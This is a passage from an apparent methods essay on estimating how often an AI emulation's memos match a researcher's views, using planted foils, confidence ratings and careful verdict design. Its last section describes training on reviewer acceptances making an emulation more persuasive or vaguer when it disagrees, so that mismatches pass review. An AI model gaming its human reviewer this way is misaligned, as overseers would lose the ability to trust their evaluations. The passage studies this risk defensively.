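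A subtler foil keeps Ana's conclusion but replaces a step in the argument with one she has rejected in writing. Another foil is a memo by an emulation of a colleague who disagrees with her on the point. No published experiment shows how often experts accept either kind, so the lab would have to measure each separately. Suppose Ana accepts 30% of reversed conclusions and 80% of replaced steps. The formula then gives 0.92 if the emulation's mistakes are like reversed conclusions and 0.67 if they are like replaced steps. Reporting both figures is more honest than averaging them, because nobody knows how often the emulation makes each kind of mistake.

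The most realistic foils are the emulation's own mistakes. To find them, Ana has to solve problems independently, and if 89% of the emulation's memos match her view, she would need to solve about 360 to find 40 mismatches. Solving that many would make the formula unnecessary. But a handful of real mistakes can show whether the manufactured foils are realistic enough. If Ana later accepts eight of ten real mistakes but only half of the manufactured foils, the foils are probably too easy to spot. She would have to wait months after solving the problems before reviewing these memos, since otherwise she might remember the problems.

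To create known matches, the lab could take conclusions from Ana's private notes, make sure the emulation has never seen the notes, and have it write up the conclusions as memos. Ana may have changed her mind since writing the notes, which would lower *g* even if the review worked properly. The lab can reduce this problem by using recent notes.

Foils also change how Ana reads. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues had students search displays of letter-like shapes for two rare targets, a T and an O. The students found 68% of the targets in ordinary blocks, and 76% when the researchers added extra trials that always contained a target. A further experiment suggested that the extra trials helped because they made targets seem more common, not because they came with feedback. Detection also rose in the ratings of strangers' faces, where Sagana and colleagues report that participants noticed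 35% of the first altered scores, 40% of the second and 47% of the third.

This is good for the review, but an *f* measured in batches with foils applies only to batches with foils. If the lab measures Ana once and then stops including foils, she will probably become less careful, and the old figure will be too low. Foils may also make her more careful only about the kinds of mistake she has seen. When all the extra trials in Becker and colleagues' study contained the same target, students found no more of the other target. If the lab's foils are all reversed conclusions, Ana could learn to check conclusions and read the arguments less closely.

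With 40 foils for every 100 memos, Ana spends almost 30% of her reviewing time on foils. They could also influence her views, since each one is a well-written argument for something she doesn't believe, and in the Swedish political surveys the effects of accepting false answers were still detectable a week later. The lab should therefore tell her which memos were foils as soon as she finishes a batch. It can also avoid deceiving her by telling her in advance that there will be foils, without saying how many.

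### Before Ana reads the memo

Ana could write down her own conclusion before she opens the memo. The best argument for this comes from research on hindsight bias, in which people who learn an answer misremember their own earlier answer as closer to the correct one than it was. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of someone who guesses that people use 30 muscles to talk, learns that the number is 72, and later has to recall the guess. The bias appears even when researchers tell people to ignore what they have learned.

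Feeling certain about a memory doesn't make it more reliable. In a study reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants learned some of the true outcomes and then judged how probable various outcomes had been. At a follow-up, the true outcome influenced them about twice as much when they said they remembered their earlier responses exactly as when they only recognised the scenario. Even if Ana says she clearly remembers always having held the memo's view, the lab should check her notes.

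There is little evidence that writing a conclusion first makes people better at rejecting a machine's mistakes. In a randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who made their own diagnosis before seeing an AI system's opinion scored 82% on average, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The difference was not significant. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw its reasoning. When the AI's answer was biased, the physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't help.

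Both studies scored the final diagnosis. A written conclusion helps the review mainly because someone other than Ana can compare it with the memo. The reasoning for this is sound, but it is not an experimental finding. Writing a full conclusion also takes time. Ana could write a quick answer in half an hour, but a week's work might change her mind, and a memo that matched her considered view would then look like a mismatch. A lab could ask for quick answers on most problems and full ones on a few chosen at random, to see how often the two differ.

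The lab could also present the memo as a stranger's work. There is mixed evidence that this would make Ana more critical. The logic experiments by Trouche and colleagues can't separate the effect of authorship from that of disagreement, and a similar label made little difference to Cochran's students. The label could also lower *g*, if Ana becomes critical of good memos as well as bad ones. And the lab would have to lie to her, which she would probably notice because the memo sounds like her. If some foils come from emulations of her colleagues, the lab can truthfully say that the memo may be based on her or on somebody else.

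Warnings may help, since one seems to have roughly doubled the share of swaps that eyewitnesses objected to immediately, though they still missed most of them. But even the trained physicians in the ChatGPT trial did worse when given bad advice. Warnings take little effort to give, but a reviewer who expects errors may reject more good memos, and the effect may fade over successive batches.

A specific instruction may work better than a general warning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts designed to make people stop and think, with 214 people reviewing an AI system's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the task more demanding. The results also suggest that combining several prompts may be useless or even harmful. Ana could list the memo's main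 assumptions and mark any that she wouldn't have made. This would be most useful against foils with a replaced step, though nobody has tested it on that kind of mistake.

### Recording the verdict

Ana should be able to reject a memo easily and without offending anyone. An explicit option to reject would make it clear that objecting is part of the task, which should reduce the silent detections that Grassi and colleagues found. People in the Swedish tablet surveys, who had a button for changing their answers, caught far more swaps than Wu's annotators, who had none. The studies differed in many other ways, though, and Vogel and colleagues' participants accepted most swapped faces despite having a button.

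The effect of removing the interviewer is less certain. Detection was only slightly higher on the Argentine website than in the street, and the larger difference in the American study of Clinton and Trump could have other causes. The people Ana might offend are the emulation's developers. Sending her verdicts to someone outside that team would remove this pressure with little effort, although only reasoning supports this suggestion.

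Reviewers should also have more answers than yes and no. Ana could say that the memo is close but not hers, that it has changed her mind, or that she can't tell. Without these options, each reviewer will sort such cases into "yes" or "no" differently. The lab must decide beforehand which answers count as acceptances, or it could later choose the rule that makes the emulation look best.

Asking how confident she is takes a few seconds. On the Argentine website, Rieznik and colleagues found that people corrected about 85% of the altered answers when their confidence in the answer on the screen was low and about 5% when it was high. So confidence and rejection mostly reflect the same doubt. People who let a false answer stand were slightly less confident. That difference is too small to judge a single memo by, but it could be useful across a batch.

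The lab could also count only confident acceptances. In an invented example, this lowers *g* from 0.95 to 0.75 and *f* from 0.8 to 0.3. The gap between them triples, which makes the estimate much more precise even though Ana now seems to reject a quarter of her own views. The lab would have to choose the confidence threshold using one set of foils and measure *f* with another, because a threshold tuned to one set will look better on that set than on new memos.

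It is harder to decide whether Ana should see the arguments before or after she gives her verdict. The lab might show her only the conclusion at first, in case the memo's reasons persuade her. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists in the United States diagnose 20 real cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

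Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring about 12 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in about 30% of cases with or without detailed reasoning, but in 80% of cases when the wrong diagnosis headed a ranked list. Some of the overall improvement came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. Still, the results don't support hiding a memo's reasons from Ana, who can't catch a bad argument she hasn't seen. They do suggest some caution about memos that list several positions before recommending one, since a reader may feel that the alternatives have already been considered for her.

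Ana could judge the conclusion alone, then again after reading the whole memo. If she rejects the conclusion at first and then accepts it, the memo has probably persuaded her, but the memo may not match what she would have thought on her own. This takes little extra time, but she may be reluctant to change her first verdict.

Asking Ana for her own reasons could help her catch mismatches, but it could also move her further towards the ones she misses, as in the political surveys. To get the benefit while limiting the damage, Ana could give a verdict, write her reasons, and then confirm or change the verdict. The lab would record both verdicts and calculate *f* and *g* for each. Nobody has tested this sequence, and writing reasons for 140 memos would be a lot of work, so the lab might ask for them on only a sample.

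### When the emulation learns from Ana's acceptances

A lab that collects thousands of verdicts will be tempted to train the next emulation on them. This training can raise Ana's acceptance rate by making the emulation agree with her more often, which is what the lab wants. It can also raise the rate by making the emulation more persuasive when it disagrees with her, or its claims too vague for her to reject.

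Suppose that two-thirds of the emulation's memos match Ana's view and that she accepts 95% of matches and 80% of mismatches, so her acceptance rate is 90%. After training, the emulation still matches her view two-thirds of the time, but its memos are more persuasive and she accepts 90% of mismatches. Her acceptance rate rises to 93%. If the lab still uses the old *f* of 0.8, the formula gives a match rate of 89%, up from 67%, even though the only change is that the mismatched memos have become more convincing.

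Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with AI judges. Error rates measured on one model may not apply to another, because the judge may be better at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. On biology questions, one judge accepted a larger share of right answers (*g*) than of wrong answers (*f*), but the gap was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for another. Reusing error rates in such cases can make the worse model look better, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. The correction divides by *g* − *f*, so an error in *f* distorts the result more when the gap is small.

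The lab therefore needs new foils for each version of the emulation, and the version under review should write them. If the new emulation is more persuasive, its foils will be too, and *f* will rise. But these foils are also the most likely to change Ana's mind. It would be safer to train the emulation on the conclusions she reached independently and use her verdicts only for evaluation. This gives the lab far less training data, because independent conclusions take the most work to collect.

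Leaving the verdicts out of training doesn't remove the pressure entirely. Developers who compare ten versions and keep the one that Ana accepts most often are also selecting for acceptability. An emulation that revises a single memo until she approves it can have a similar effect. If she accepts half of the mismatched memos, and the revisions improve only the wording, a mismatched memo has an 88% chance of being accepted within three attempts. The lab should estimate *p* from her first verdict on each memo and count later approvals separately.
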